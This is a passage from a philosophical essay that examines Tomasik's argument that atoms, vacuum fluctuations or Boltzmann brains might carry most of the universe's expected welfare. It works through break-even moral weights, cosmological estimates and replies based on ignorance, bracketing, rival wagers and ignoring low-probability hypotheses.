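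3. *Count.* There are *N* of them, and *N* is so large that *p* × *w* × *N* exceeds the number of clearly implemented minds, such as those of people.
4. *Additivity.* Welfare adds up without limit, so *N* minds of weight *w* matter as much as *N* × *w* people.
5. *Expected value.* We should rank our options by the probability-weighted sum of their value.

It follows that most of the expected welfare in the world belongs to hidden minds, whether or not anyone can affect them.

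People who reject the conclusion disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Ignoring hypotheses with very low credence means giving up premise 5, which counts every possibility in proportion to its probability. Putting an upper limit on value means giving up premise 4, since further minds add nothing beyond the limit. Those who call the view absurd, or who think our own existence is evidence against it, reject premise 1. Tomasik worries instead about multiplying *p* by *w*. He thinks whether atoms matter is a moral question, so the multiplication assumes that rival moral views measure value on a common scale.

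### The break-even weight

Tomasik's essay on physics, published on the website Reducing Suffering, gives round figures for premise 3. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and Earth has about 10¹⁰ people. If an atom has more than 10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, the atoms together outweigh humanity. Because this compares an atom with a whole person, *w* must include any discount for how simple the atom's computation is, as well as for how badly the atom performs it.

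That calculation assumes we are certain that atoms count. For someone whose credence is 1 in 1,000, the two sides balance when

*w* = 10¹⁰ ÷ (10⁻³ × 10⁸⁰) = 10⁻⁶⁷

If each extra bit in a mapping halves its weight, both thresholds can be expressed as description lengths. A weight of 10⁻⁷⁰ corresponds to a mapping about 233 bits longer than the one for a working brain, and a weight of 10⁻⁶⁷ to one about 223 bits longer, so becoming a thousand times less confident changes the threshold by only about ten bits.

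In ordinary text, 233 bits is about 29 characters. The penalty for length removes contrived people but not very simple computations, so people outweigh atoms in the sum only if an atom's computation is in itself worth less than 10⁻⁷⁰ of what a person's brain computes. Few people have views that precise. Someone who says that an atom matters a billionth of a billionth of a billionth as much as a person probably means that it doesn't matter, but that fraction, 10⁻²⁷, is 43 orders of magnitude above the threshold.

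The comparison is lopsided because it sets the atoms of the whole observable universe against the people of one planet. Earth alone has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, which gives a break-even weight of 10⁻⁴⁰. Tomasik also counts 10¹⁹ insects and 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth. For people to matter most collectively, one person must have more than 10⁹ times the weight of an insect, 10²⁰ times that of a bacterium, and 10⁴⁰ times that of an atom.

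He suspects that either the smallest things or the largest must dominate, because a simple curve usually has its highest point at one end. That is right if weight falls as a fixed power of the count. If *w* is proportional to *N*⁻ᵃ, the total at each scale is proportional to *N*¹⁻ᵃ, which either always rises or always falls as *N* grows, unless *a* is exactly 1. But weight need not follow such a rule. It could fall slowly from people to insects and then drop sharply somewhere below bacteria. Then animals of some middle size would matter most.

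### Atoms against the people of the future

Ten billion people may be only a small fraction of everyone who will ever live. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) estimates how many people a civilisation could support if it spread as far as physics permits. For digital people, Newberry assumes that each uses 20 watts, roughly as much as a human brain, and that 1 per cent of starlight is available to power them. This gives about 10⁴⁴ lives per century, or 10⁵⁴ lives over a trillion years (10¹⁰ centuries).

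The 10⁵⁴ lives and the 10⁸⁰ atoms cover different periods and regions, so their ratio, 10⁻²⁶, is not the break-even weight. The lives are spread over a trillion years, while the atoms are counted at one moment. The atom count also covers the whole observable universe, but Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the accelerating expansion of space puts everything more than 16.5 billion light years away permanently beyond our influence. About 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion observable galaxies lie within that distance, so about 5 × 10⁷⁸ of the atoms do too.

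If a life lasts a century, each century contains 10⁴⁴ lives and 5 × 10⁷⁸ atom-centuries. The break-even weight is then 2 × 10⁻³⁵, or 115 bits. With a credence of 1 in 1,000, it is 2 × 10⁻³², or 105 bits. Extending the comparison to a trillion years multiplies both sides by 10¹⁰, so the ratio doesn't change. Filling the reachable universe with people therefore raises the threshold by about 35 orders of magnitude, but atoms still dominate the sum if each matters at least a billionth of a billionth of a billionth as much as a person.

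Bostrom gives a larger estimate in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calculates that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives, each lasting 100 subjective years, could be emulated. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of one of the book's chapters, puts the computing budget at about 10⁸⁵ operations, or 10²⁷ per life. Over a trillion years, this changes the break-even weight to 2 × 10⁻³¹.

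A subjective year is the amount of experience a person normally has in a year, however fast the computer runs. Bostrom and Shulman propose that the same computation run in half the time produces as much experience. If speed counts for emulated people, it should count for atoms too, and Tomasik points out that atomic events are far faster than anything in a brain. Suppose an atom completes 10¹⁵ rounds of its computation in the time a person takes to have one thought, and every round counts. Each round could then have 10¹⁵ times less weight than the figures above, and the atoms' total weight would still equal the people's.

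Ord describes a possibility that would increase the number of future lives far more. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. Empty space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and should cool to about 10⁻³⁰ degrees in 1.4 trillion years, so a civilisation that waited could get around 10³⁰ times as much computation from the same energy. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ lives would become 10⁸⁸. There are 5 × 10⁸⁸ atom-centuries in the first trillion years, so an atom would need a fifth of a person's weight for the two totals to be equal.

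But computers that cold would have to run extremely slowly, and the atoms would continue to exist in the meantime. If the computation took 10⁴⁴ centuries, the break-even weight would return to 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Ord also treats the factor of 10³⁰ as an upper bound, since hardware that works reliably at such temperatures may be impossible to build.

### After intelligent life

Tomasik generously supposes that intelligent computation lasts for 10²⁰⁰ years, the longest estimate he found for when every proton and neutron will have decayed. Even then, space will contain vacuum energy, around 10⁻⁹ joules per cubic metre, and on the usual description pairs of "virtual" particles will keep appearing and vanishing. If ordinary particles have a little moral weight, he reasons, virtual ones presumably do too.

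He needs a point at which to stop counting, and he chooses the time by which a quantum fluctuation should have produced a new Big Bang. One estimate puts this at 10^(10^(10^56)) years, which is a 1 followed by 10^(10^56) zeros. The vacuum therefore outlasts intelligent life by a factor of

10^(10^(10^56)) ÷ 10²⁰⁰ = 10^(10^(10^56) − 200)

Subtracting 200 from that exponent makes no practical difference, and neither does applying any ordinary weight. Even a penalty of a billion bits subtracts only about 301 million from an exponent that has 10^56 zeros after its first digit.

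The argument does not depend on Tomasik's view that consciousness comes in degrees. He says that someone who thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing should still give some probability to a pair of virtual particles being conscious. Even if that probability were 10^(−10^(10^55)), multiplying it by the duration would leave the result practically unchanged.

Ordinary observers can be outnumbered even if weakly implemented minds don't count. On the standard picture, random fluctuations in the late universe occasionally assemble a working brain with false memories, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. Tomasik gives the waiting time for the first one as about 10^(10^50) years. A new Big Bang would take so much longer that each universe would produce around 10^(10^(10^56)) Boltzmann brains. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (2026) describes the same imbalance, with a few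 ordinary observers near the beginning of a universe and infinitely many Boltzmann brains afterwards. Someone who gives rocks no weight but adds up the welfare of everything with a working brain would still find the people of the first 10²⁰⁰ years vastly outnumbered.

### Whether empty space does anything

Tomasik reports a serious physical objection to this picture. In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014), Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argue that the late universe will stop fluctuating. De Sitter space is empty and expands exponentially, and our universe will approach it if the dark energy driving its expansion keeps a constant density. Physicists usually say that de Sitter space has a slight temperature and so fluctuates forever, much as a warm gas does.

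Boddy and colleagues reply that the quantum state of such a region settles into one that does not change. A particle detector placed there would register radiation, but only because the detector would be out of equilibrium with its surroundings. The late universe contains no such detectors, and any put there would soon reach equilibrium and stop recording. On this account, a region produces a small, finite number of Boltzmann brains before it reaches this unchanging state and none afterwards.

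What Boddy and colleagues call vacuum fluctuations would remain. These have measurable effects, such as the Casimir effect, in which two metal plates very close together attract each other. But Boddy and colleagues regard the fluctuations as fixed features of a quantum state, not events that happen one after another. Tomasik thinks, though he is unsure, that the proposal gets rid of virtual particles altogether.

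It makes little difference to a computational functionalist whether virtual particles are absent or merely static. Even the simplest automaton has to switch from one state to another, and a mapping can't assign two computational states to one unchanging physical state. Putnam's proof assumes that a rock is never in the same total state twice, but a region of quiet space is always in the same state. Someone who values vacuum energy for its own sake could still count it, but her reason would have nothing to do with computation.

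Boddy and colleagues' proposal gives a future without Boltzmann brains only if our region of space belongs to a larger system with infinitely many independent quantum states. If the number is finite, the region eventually comes back close to every earlier arrangement, and Boltzmann brains return. They add that their results also depend on which version of quantum mechanics is right.

Sidan A, Tom Banks and Willy Fischler (2026), in *Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies*, describe a model in which these returns never happen even though the number of states is finite. In the model, a universe like ours sits inside a black hole in a larger universe and merges with its surroundings long before anything could recur. No observation from inside could reveal this beforehand.

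The expansion may not last. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) reports that a survey of millions of galaxies suggests the universe is expanding differently from what theory predicts, with a remote possibility that it will eventually collapse. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, another large map of galaxies, also do not quite fit the leading theory. A and colleagues think the evidence still points to a de Sitter future.

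These doubts are good reasons not to believe in an eternity of fluctuations, but they barely affect the expected value. If there is only one chance in 1,000 that empty space keeps fluctuating, the expected duration loses three of the 10^56 zeros in 10^(10^56). Tomasik says that without eternal fluctuations the case for physics is "less of a slam dunk", and relies instead on the ordinary matter and energy that outnumber minds in the meantime. A strict expected-value maximiser can't ignore the fluctuations just because they are unlikely, so she doesn't need this second argument.

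### A tiny credence or a tiny weight

The argument began with atoms that might matter a minute amount, but it now relies on a cosmological possibility that many physicists reject. These are different problems, although expected value theory treats them alike because only the product of *p*, *w* and *N* matters.

Suppose Ruth thinks consciousness is all or nothing. She is almost sure that atoms have none, but she gives a probability of 10⁻⁷⁰ to the hypothesis that every hydrogen atom feels as much as a person. Omar thinks consciousness fades gradually as systems get simpler. He gives a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that each hydrogen atom has 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much consciousness as a person.

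| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Credence *p* | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1/2 |
| Weight *w* of each atom | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Value of 10⁸⁰ atoms if the hypothesis is true | 10⁸⁰ people | 2 × 10¹⁰ people |
| Expected value | 10¹⁰ people | 10¹⁰ people |

Ruth and Omar both get an expected value equal to the present population of Earth. Ruth's case is fanaticism proper, with a minute chance of an enormous amount of value, as in Pascal's mugging. Omar's case is not fanatical. He has an even chance of something worth twenty billion people, which anybody would take seriously if actual people were at stake. The claim that so many trivial amounts of value could add up to that much is the strange part of his case.

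A remedy for one of these problems can leave the other unsolved. If Ruth and Omar ignore any hypothesis with a probability below one in a trillion, Ruth can disregard atoms, but Omar still has to count them. Capping the value of any outcome at that of 10³⁰ people has the same effect. Ruth's expected value drops to at most 10⁻⁴⁰ of a person, but Omar's doesn't change, because his atoms are worth far less than the cap even if his hypothesis is true.

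Omar needs a reason to deny that trivial amounts add up. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, mentions a "lexical" view on which no quantity of "micro-discomfort" in electrons or bacteria could be worse than a single instance of extreme suffering. This view would let Omar put one tortured person ahead of all his atoms. It doesn't help Ruth, since on her hypothesis each atom could be in agony. It may make her position worse, because a strict version ranks the smallest chance of extreme suffering above any amount of mild discomfort. In a separate argument that does apply to Ruth, Vinding suggests that suffering in simple systems may be too improbable to deserve priority, and that speculative harms from worrying about it might cancel the speculative benefits.

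Switching from total to average welfare would not help Omar. For a population of fixed size, the average rises exactly when the total does. If the size can change, adding a being with welfare *x* to *N* others whose average is *a* changes the average by

(*x* − *a*) ÷ (*N* + 1)

When *N* is enormous, the denominator is practically the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the largest sum of *x* − *a*. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) similarly concludes that average utilitarians who can affect only a finite part of an infinite world should add up how far each life is above or below the background average. If the hidden minds form the background, and their pleasures and pains nearly cancel, that average is close to zero and the average utilitarian adds up welfare much as a totalist does.

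Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as Ruth's and Omar's. Someone may arrive at a small expected weight by giving a one-in-a-million chance to a generous rule for weighting mappings, so that the small number partly reflects her low credence in the rule. She keeps the rule if she ignores only probabilities below one in a billion, but if her cut-off is one in 100,000, she drops it and may lose most of the expected weight as well. She therefore has to work out how she got the small number before she can tell which remedy would remove it.

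### An infinite count

The universe may also be infinite. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends an alternative to expected value theory, notes that cosmologists have proposed no upper bound on the universe's size and that the number of beings with moral status may well be infinite. Infinitely many atoms would outweigh any finite number of people if each atom had the same weight above zero, however small. The size of *p* would no longer matter either, because any positive fraction of infinity is infinite.

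However, an infinite universe could also contain infinitely many people, and then both totals would be infinite. Even if each large region of space held only one person for every 10⁷⁰ atoms, one could pair every person with exactly one atom, with no atoms left over. As *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) explains, rearranging infinitely many amounts of welfare can change their total, and space has no natural starting point for adding them up. The paper explores the hyperreal numbers, which can represent a finite gain on top of an infinite total, but concludes that the method needs much more development before it could work in a physically realistic universe.

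Tomasik runs into the same difficulty with time. In a single universe that lasts forever, a finite period of intelligence precedes an infinite period of vacuum. If he instead considers a family of universes, in which each one produces a new Big Bang after every long period, the ratio of Big Bangs to long periods goes 1/1, 2/3, 4/7, 8/15, approaching one half. Each period of intelligence then comes with about two long periods of vacuum, so the comparison is finite again.

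Comparing only what differs between two options can avoid some of this. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* describes one such rule, which adds up the differences in each being's welfare and ranks the options whenever that sum converges. Everything beyond our reach is the same whichever option we choose, so it adds nothing to the sum. If Ord is right about the limits of our influence, at most 5 × 10⁷⁸ of today's atoms remain in the comparison, however large the universe is.

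## What a decision about matter, AI or space settlement could change

Expected value theory ranks options by the differences between their values, so even hidden minds within our reach are irrelevant to a choice that leaves them as they are. Suppose someone is choosing between A and B, and she believes the universe contains hidden minds with an expected welfare of *H*, which neither option affects. She has to add *H* to the value of both options, and it disappears when she compares them:

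(A + *H*) − (B + *H*) = A − B

*H* could be a trillion times the welfare of humanity and her ranking would stay the same. Hidden minds matter to her decision only if one option leaves them better or worse off than the other. Their contribution is then

*p* × change in (*N* × *w* × *u*)

where *u* is now the average welfare of a hidden mind before weighting, and is negative if such minds mostly suffer. A choice could change *N* by altering how much matter there is, or how much goes on inside it. It could change *w* by turning matter into a kind that implements minds more or less clearly, and *u* by shifting the balance of good and bad.

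### Turning a body's worth of matter into a mind

A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, according to Tomasik's essay on physics on Reducing Suffering. Suppose engineers take that many atoms from an asteroid and build a computer that runs one digital mind, as clearly implemented as a working brain. To give the atoms as much importance as possible, suppose also that each atom's welfare, before weighting, was as high as the digital mind's, and that building the computer destroys all of it. Tomasik doesn't work through this case, but the arithmetic is short. The engineers gain one person's welfare and lose an expected *p* × *w* × 7 × 10²⁷. The loss is larger only if

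*p* × *w* > 1 ÷ (7 × 10²⁷) ≈ 10⁻²⁸

The threshold for this decision is 42 orders of magnitude higher than the 10⁻⁷⁰ we found when comparing the atoms of the observable universe with the people on Earth. It is higher because this decision sets 7 × 10²⁷ atoms against one mind, while the earlier comparison set 10⁷⁰ atoms against each person.

Someone whose *p* × *w* is 10⁻⁴⁰ must therefore hold two views that sound inconsistent. She thinks the atoms of the observable universe have the same expected welfare as 10⁴⁰ people, which is 10³⁰ times the population of Earth. She also thinks the atoms in the asteroid computer have less than a trillionth of one person's expected welfare, so she should let the engineers build the computer.

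The threshold depends on how much matter each mind uses. If a one-gram computer could run the mind, only about 10²³ atoms would be at stake, and *p* × *w* would have to exceed 10⁻²³. How space is settled matters for the same reason. Newberry's estimate of 10⁴⁴ digital people living at once assumes they run on a small share of starlight. If each needed a body's worth of matter, they would use about one in seven million of the atoms within reach. If supporting them meant taking apart every star and planet, 5 × 10³⁴ atoms would be at stake for each person, and the threshold would fall to 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

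Some people's estimates are well above all of these thresholds. In *The Last Stop on the Crazy Train*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) doubts that atoms are conscious, but suggests a one in 10¹⁰ chance that they are and that, if so, each has a capacity for welfare 10¹⁰ times smaller than ours. On these figures, Earth's 10⁵⁰ atoms have the expected importance of 10³⁰ people, and the atoms in one human body have that of 70 million people. Anyone who accepts the figures should therefore worry about the asteroid.

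### What conversion does to the atoms

The assumption that building a computer destroys all the welfare in its atoms is extreme. If building it changes only a fraction *f* of that welfare, the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (7 × 10²⁷ × *f*). With *f* at one in a million, *p* × *w* has to exceed about 10⁻²². On Bentham's Bulldog's figures, the atoms still matter if *f* is more than one in 70 million, but they don't affect the decision at all if *f* is zero.

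There are good reasons to think it might be zero. According to the strongest form of pancomputationalism, the asteroid and the computer made from it both implement every computation, so the conversion neither adds nor removes any. Very simple computations are no easier to affect. Any physical process implements the automaton that passes once from one state to another, and an electron repels its neighbours in a microchip just as it does in a rock. Tomasik also raises the possibility that sentience in physics is proportional to energy. Energy is conserved, so we could then move sentience but never change how much exists.

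If physical activity matters instead, temperature might make a difference. Erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, so a computer in space could release a hundredth as much heat per erased bit as one at room temperature. Tomasik asks whether this waste heat might have moral status too, and whether a less efficient computer would then matter more per operation. If so, engineers who save energy would unintentionally reduce the amount of hidden mental life.

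Improving the quality of that mental life seems harder. Nobody could supervise every atom, since the supervisor would presumably have to be made of many atoms. Tomasik suggests that a very advanced civilisation could instead favour some physical processes over others. If events in the sun are more painful than events in asteroids, the civilisation could speed up the conversion of solar matter into heavy metals. He offers this as an example of what might be possible and says he has no idea which processes are worse.

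Bentham's Bulldog points out that philosophers who think atoms are conscious usually think this consciousness carries over into the brains the atoms make up. The best way to help atoms may then be to help animals and people, whose needs we already know something about. This makes sense for atoms in brains, but almost all atoms are outside brains.

### Effects that outlast civilisation

The asteroid example also assumes that the digital mind and the change in the atoms last equally long. Suppose instead that the computer runs for a trillion years, but the atoms stay changed for 10²⁰⁰ years, Tomasik's upper estimate for how long matter lasts. The loss becomes 10¹⁸⁸ times greater relative to the gain, and the threshold drops to about 10⁻²¹⁶. Someone who gives atoms far too little weight to affect the comparison of totals could therefore still have to put them first in this decision.

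Ordinary construction probably has no such effect. When the computer stops running, it becomes cold matter, and after enough time it may differ very little from the asteroid it replaced. A lasting effect would require a permanent change to physics. Tomasik's example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if a small region dropped into a lower one, a bubble with different constants of nature would spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. He calls triggering it a very bad idea, since it would end almost everything people value and might increase suffering in physics. But he thinks there may be other, undiscovered ways to change physics permanently, which a civilisation could consider near the end of its life, when it had little left to lose.

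One objection is that if empty space fluctuates forever, a superintelligence will eventually form by chance and do whatever we could have done. Tomasik replies that our choice would still make a difference for an astronomical number of years before that. If physics can be permanently changed in more than one way, whoever acts first also determines which change happens, and a civilisation could choose deliberately rather than leave it to chance. That is an advantage only if the civilisation chooses well, and Tomasik fears that our descendants might prefer a livelier universe with more happiness and more suffering.

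Tomasik concludes that, for someone who gives physics any weight, the search for permanent changes may matter more than anything else intelligent life does. This conclusion comes from multiplying a small probability that such a change is possible by an enormous duration. The high threshold in the asteroid example therefore doesn't protect a strict expected-value maximiser unless she is certain that nobody can permanently change physics.

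### Filling space, leaving it alone or waiting

Someone whose *p* × *w* is well below 10⁻²⁸, and who rules out lasting effects, can decide whether to fill space with computers by asking whether the minds in them would have good lives. Someone with a much higher estimate can do the same if they think that turning matter into computers leaves its atoms as they were.

Above the threshold, if conversion does affect atoms, its effect on them outweighs its effect on digital minds. Building computers across the galaxy would be worthwhile if atoms fare better in microchips than in rock, even if nobody ever switched the computers on. If atoms fare worse, it would be wrong to convert the asteroids, however happy the digital minds would be. Leaving matter alone could also be wrong, because the stars would go on burning, and if what happens inside them is painful, a civilisation able to stop it would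 be choosing to let it continue.

People who agree on all the facts may still want opposite things. Suppose a cloud of gas contains 100 units of happiness and 60 units of suffering, and a project would double both. Someone who gives them equal weight sees the balance rise from 40 to 80 and supports the project. Someone who counts suffering double sees it fall from −20 to −40 and opposes it.

Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, notes that this disagreement affects how people should regard advanced AI and space settlement. If most of the universe is dead, settling it looks dangerous to him because it would allow vast numbers of new minds to suffer. If matter already suffers, he has a reason to hope for intelligence powerful enough to reduce that suffering. But people who care mainly about happiness may want to use the same intelligence to increase the mental activity in physics,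 and he suspects that it is easier to increase the amount of physics than to reduce it.

He is therefore unsure whether people with his values should draw attention to the subject. Greater concern would help if most people came to see more suffering than happiness in physics. But if they saw more happiness, or thought they could create it, they might try to expand physics, and it would have been better to keep quiet. People who value existence, complexity or beauty for their own sake might also support that expansion.

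Dividing the cosmos would not fully settle this dispute. Sharing can work well when two sides want different things. In Bostrom and Shulman's example, 99.99 per cent of resources go to digital minds that gain enormously from them and 0.01 per cent to humans. Total utilitarians get almost everything they want, and humans still become astronomically rich. But someone who wants less suffering in matter will object to suffering in the other side's galaxies as much as in her own, so she would need an agreement about how each side may use its share.

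Waiting is attractive when a decision is this uncertain. Bostrom and Shulman recommend avoiding too many permanent choices early and letting the long-term future depend on careful reflection. Delay matters little for a single asteroid, which will still be there in a million years. It matters more for distant galaxies, because the expansion of space keeps carrying them out of reach. Waiting would be most valuable before a permanent change to physics, because a mistake could never be corrected.

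Bentham's Bulldog goes further, arguing that the best response to every strange argument with astronomical stakes is to protect humanity's long-term future, because people with better technology will be better able to promote whatever matters most. In the comments, Jim Buhler asked why we should expect this to do more good than harm once we count all the atoms those people will affect. Another reader, titotal, objected that many of these arguments imply that people make the world worse, so a long human future would be the worst possible outcome. Toby Crisford pointed out that someone who lets unlikely but astronomical outcomes dominate their decisions should reduce extinction risk mainly in the scenarios where those outcomes are possible. This may require quite different actions from reducing extinction risk overall.

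Deferring to later agents is a good plan only if they will be wiser and want roughly the right things. Both sides of the dispute over the gas cloud can hope that their descendants will understand physics better, but they can't both expect those descendants to share their view of how much suffering matters.

### The reply from ignorance

The argument so far depends on someone being able to work out whether an action helps or harms the hidden minds. Arepo, a commenter on the Felicifia forum, denied that anyone could. He argued that if grains of sand feel pain for no evolutionary reason, we can't predict how or why they feel it, and that without information we should assume our options have equal expected value. Tomasik suggested much the same in his 2006 email. If an action is as likely to help the atoms as to harm them by the same amount, its expected effect on them is zero, however many there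 are.

Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) develop this reply in detail in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*. They discuss a view on which physics describes only what matter does, and consciousness is part of what matter is in itself. The view raises the same practical problem, though it isn't a theory about computation. They agree that we can affect electrons. When an electron meets its antiparticle, the positron, both disappear and leave two photons. If death is bad for someone because it deprives them of a good future, then whether this harms or benefits the electron depends on whether its future would have been good or bad, and we have no idea which.

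Electrons move away from each other and towards protons, but we can't infer anything about what they like from this. If eels moved away from other eels and towards some other animal, biologists could infer something about what eels like, because evolution and physiology connect an animal's behaviour to its feelings, a connection we can't rely on for electrons. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to sentient aliens too far away for us ever to reach, whose welfare matters but gives us no reason to act differently.

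*If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?* gives two possible interpretations of this symmetry. Electrons may have good or bad experiences that we can't tell apart, or their behaviour may be too simple to fit either pattern, which would be some evidence that their experiences are neither good nor bad. Under the first interpretation, the expected change is zero, but *p*, the probability that there is any welfare to affect, stays the same. The second interpretation lowers *p*.

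Tomasik now thinks a little more reflection could upset this balance, and adds that it never existed for anyone who gives suffering extra weight. If a project is equally likely to create 100 units of happiness or 100 units of suffering, someone who counts suffering double expects a loss of 50. He also suspects that people stop thinking about the question early because they don't want to discover that they should spend their lives helping atoms.

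A very slight reason to expect harm rather than benefit would break the symmetry. On Bentham's Bulldog's figures, converting the asteroid could raise or lower welfare by the equivalent of 70 million people's. If the probability of harm is 50 per cent plus *ε*, the expected net harm is 2*ε* × 70 million people's welfare. This outweighs the one digital mind once *ε* exceeds about 7 in a billion, so a 50.0000008 per cent probability of harm would be enough to stop the project. Somebody whose *p* × *w* was only 10⁻²⁷ would have seven people's welfare at stake, and would need to be about 57 per cent sure of harm.

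Tomasik's own attempts to find a reason conflict. He thinks processes resembling aversion and attraction should roughly balance. But he also suggests that a force of any kind might mean a particle is dissatisfied and trying to change its state, which would make a cold, quiet universe the best one. Some Buddhists and the philosopher Schopenhauer likewise saw all striving as a form of suffering. By contrast, an April Fools' post described the universe's slow expansion as ever-growing pain and separation, and Tomasik replied that matter might prefer to spread out and calm down. None of these readings seems much better supported than its opposite, though it would be surprising if they were balanced to eight decimal places.

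Research would still have value if the chances of benefit and harm were exactly equal. Suppose each is one half, with the welfare of 70 million people at stake. Engineers who knew which way the effect went would build the computer only if it helped, so that knowledge would be worth about 35 million people's welfare in expectation. A research programme with a one-in-a-million chance of finding the answer would be worth the welfare of about 35 people.

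Gottlieb and Fischer anticipate the objection that we should spend heavily on studying electron welfare. They reply that the objection depends on a controversial decision theory that tells us to maximise, and that the odds of success are very low because nobody knows how to begin. The first point is fair, but accepting it means giving up the theory that produced the problem. The second isn't enough for an expected-value maximiser to reject the spending, because the stakes are so large that even a small probability of success could justify it.

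People already disagree about whether such research is possible even for soil animals and microbes. In a discussion under *What would you do to increase the welfare of sentient soil animals*, Henry Howard wrote that even with a billion dollars he wouldn't know how to begin finding out whether soil microbes are sentient or whether their lives are good. Vasco Grilo replied that researchers could extend existing comparisons of welfare across species to mites, nematodes and some microorganisms. Researchers making those comparisons can study nervous systems, or at least living cells, which atoms don't have.

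The ignorance reply also doesn't have to assume that harm and benefit are equally likely. Someone might say that the probability of harm is between 40 and 60 per cent and refuse to choose a number. Converting the asteroid then has an expected effect on the atoms between a loss of 14 million people's welfare and a gain of the same size, so she can't say whether it is better than doing nothing. But she also can't say whether feeding a hungry child is better than doing nothing, if that also moves a lot of atoms around.

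Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In their "bottom-up" version, we leave out every individual for whom we can't say which option is better and add up the effects on everyone else, so we would ignore the atoms but still count the child. In the "top-down" version, we look for the largest groups of individuals for which we can say which option is better.

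Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree about the same action. Suppose an action will either give atom X two units of welfare and take one from atom Y, or do the opposite, and we have no idea which. Bottom-up bracketing considers each atom separately and leaves both out, because each might gain or lose, so it finds no reason to act. Top-down bracketing counts the two atoms as a group and favours the action, because their total welfare is certain to rise by one unit. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that both versions can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. They argue that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices stops anyone from exploiting this to leave you worse off. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version as a response centred on persons.

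Bracketing gives sensible advice about the hungry child, but it departs from ordinary expected value theory. Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, argues that we shouldn't neglect the effects of our actions on soil nematodes just because those effects may be either good or bad. That seems right on the ordinary theory, because adding a small, certain gain to an enormous quantity of unknown sign leaves the sign of the total unknown.

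### Rival wagers

The oldest objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might reward only atheists. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) applies the same idea to the mugging. In its continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger asks Pascal to consider the mugger's friends, one of whom might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for keeping his wallet. That is extremely unlikely, but Pascal can't see why it is any less likely than the mugger keeping his promise.

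On this account, the mugger's trick is to make Pascal think about one remote possibility and overlook its counterparts. Hiller and Hasan say we may discount a newly noticed possibility when another with the same probability and the same reward favours the other choice. To discount a whole series of possibilities, we need a second series that matches it one to one. They don't allow us to ignore a possibility just because it is improbable. A short drive has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a slight chance of making it better, but the chance of harm is greater, so the harm counts. They also don't claim that a match always exists. The stranger admits that if the remote possibilities didn't balance, "maybe he should take your offer."

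Yudkowsky, whose 2007 blog post introduced the mugging, doubted that this kind of reply could work when the stakes are finite. One can argue that infinite rewards from rival gods cancel because they are all infinite, but finite rewards cancel only if the sums match exactly. Otherwise, the tiny differences between them determine the decision. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of possibilities than from the other. But this answer defeats the mugging only if having no reason to favour either side justifies treating their expected values as exactly equal.

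This seems most plausible for people we find in a rock only by using a contrived mapping. We can relabel such a mapping so that states it counted as agony count as bliss, whether they are states of the rock or of a computer made from it. For every way that turning the rock into a computer could harm these people, there is a matching way it could help them, and nothing about rocks or computers makes either more likely.

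The match is weaker for very simple computations. A decision that changes the amount of physical activity affects a vast number of atoms in the same way, so even a slight reason to think that activity is good or bad on balance applies to all of them. This makes the decision more like the car's emissions than the mugger's promise. For someone who gives suffering extra weight, an equal chance of creating happiness or suffering is already a reason against creating more activity. If the effects are permanent, an imbalance too small for anyone to detect could outweigh everything else.

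Pascal also has a reason to suspect that the mugger is lying. Hiller and Hasan observe that a being with such powers would hardly need a wallet, so his request for one is evidence against his claim. This reason doesn't apply to the argument that physics contains suffering, because nobody gets a wallet by making it.

Wagers on different subjects don't cancel one another either. Bentham's Bulldog lists several, including the possibility of eternal hell and the idea that every sufficiently large set of neurons in a brain has its own mind. That idea would give each of us around 2 to the power of 86 billion minds. These wagers favour different actions and have stakes of very different sizes, so there is no reason to expect them to sum to zero. A strict maximiser would have to follow whichever had the largest product of probability and stakes, and switch whenever somebody thought of one with a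 larger product.

Tomasik calls Pascalian wagers brittle because a single new consideration can reverse the recommendation. Anyone who has seen a few such reversals should expect more. He gives an example that would undercut his own wager. If we live in a computer simulation, its makers have probably saved computing power by modelling minds in detail but physics only where somebody looks closely, so most of the atoms we think we see don't exist. He therefore recommends avoiding policies that are good only if particular assumptions about sentience and physics are true, and favours making later generations more cooperative, wiser and more altruistic. An expected-value maximiser can accept this advice because she expects to learn more, but she still has to compare the value of waiting with the value of acting now, and she has to include the tiny probabilities in that comparison.

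## Ignoring hypotheses with very low credence

People routinely ignore remote possibilities, such as a meteorite landing on their picnic. Someone who is almost certain that rocks have no minds may want to ignore their welfare in the same way. She can do this systematically by choosing a threshold, treating every probability below it as zero, and maximising expected value over the remaining possibilities.

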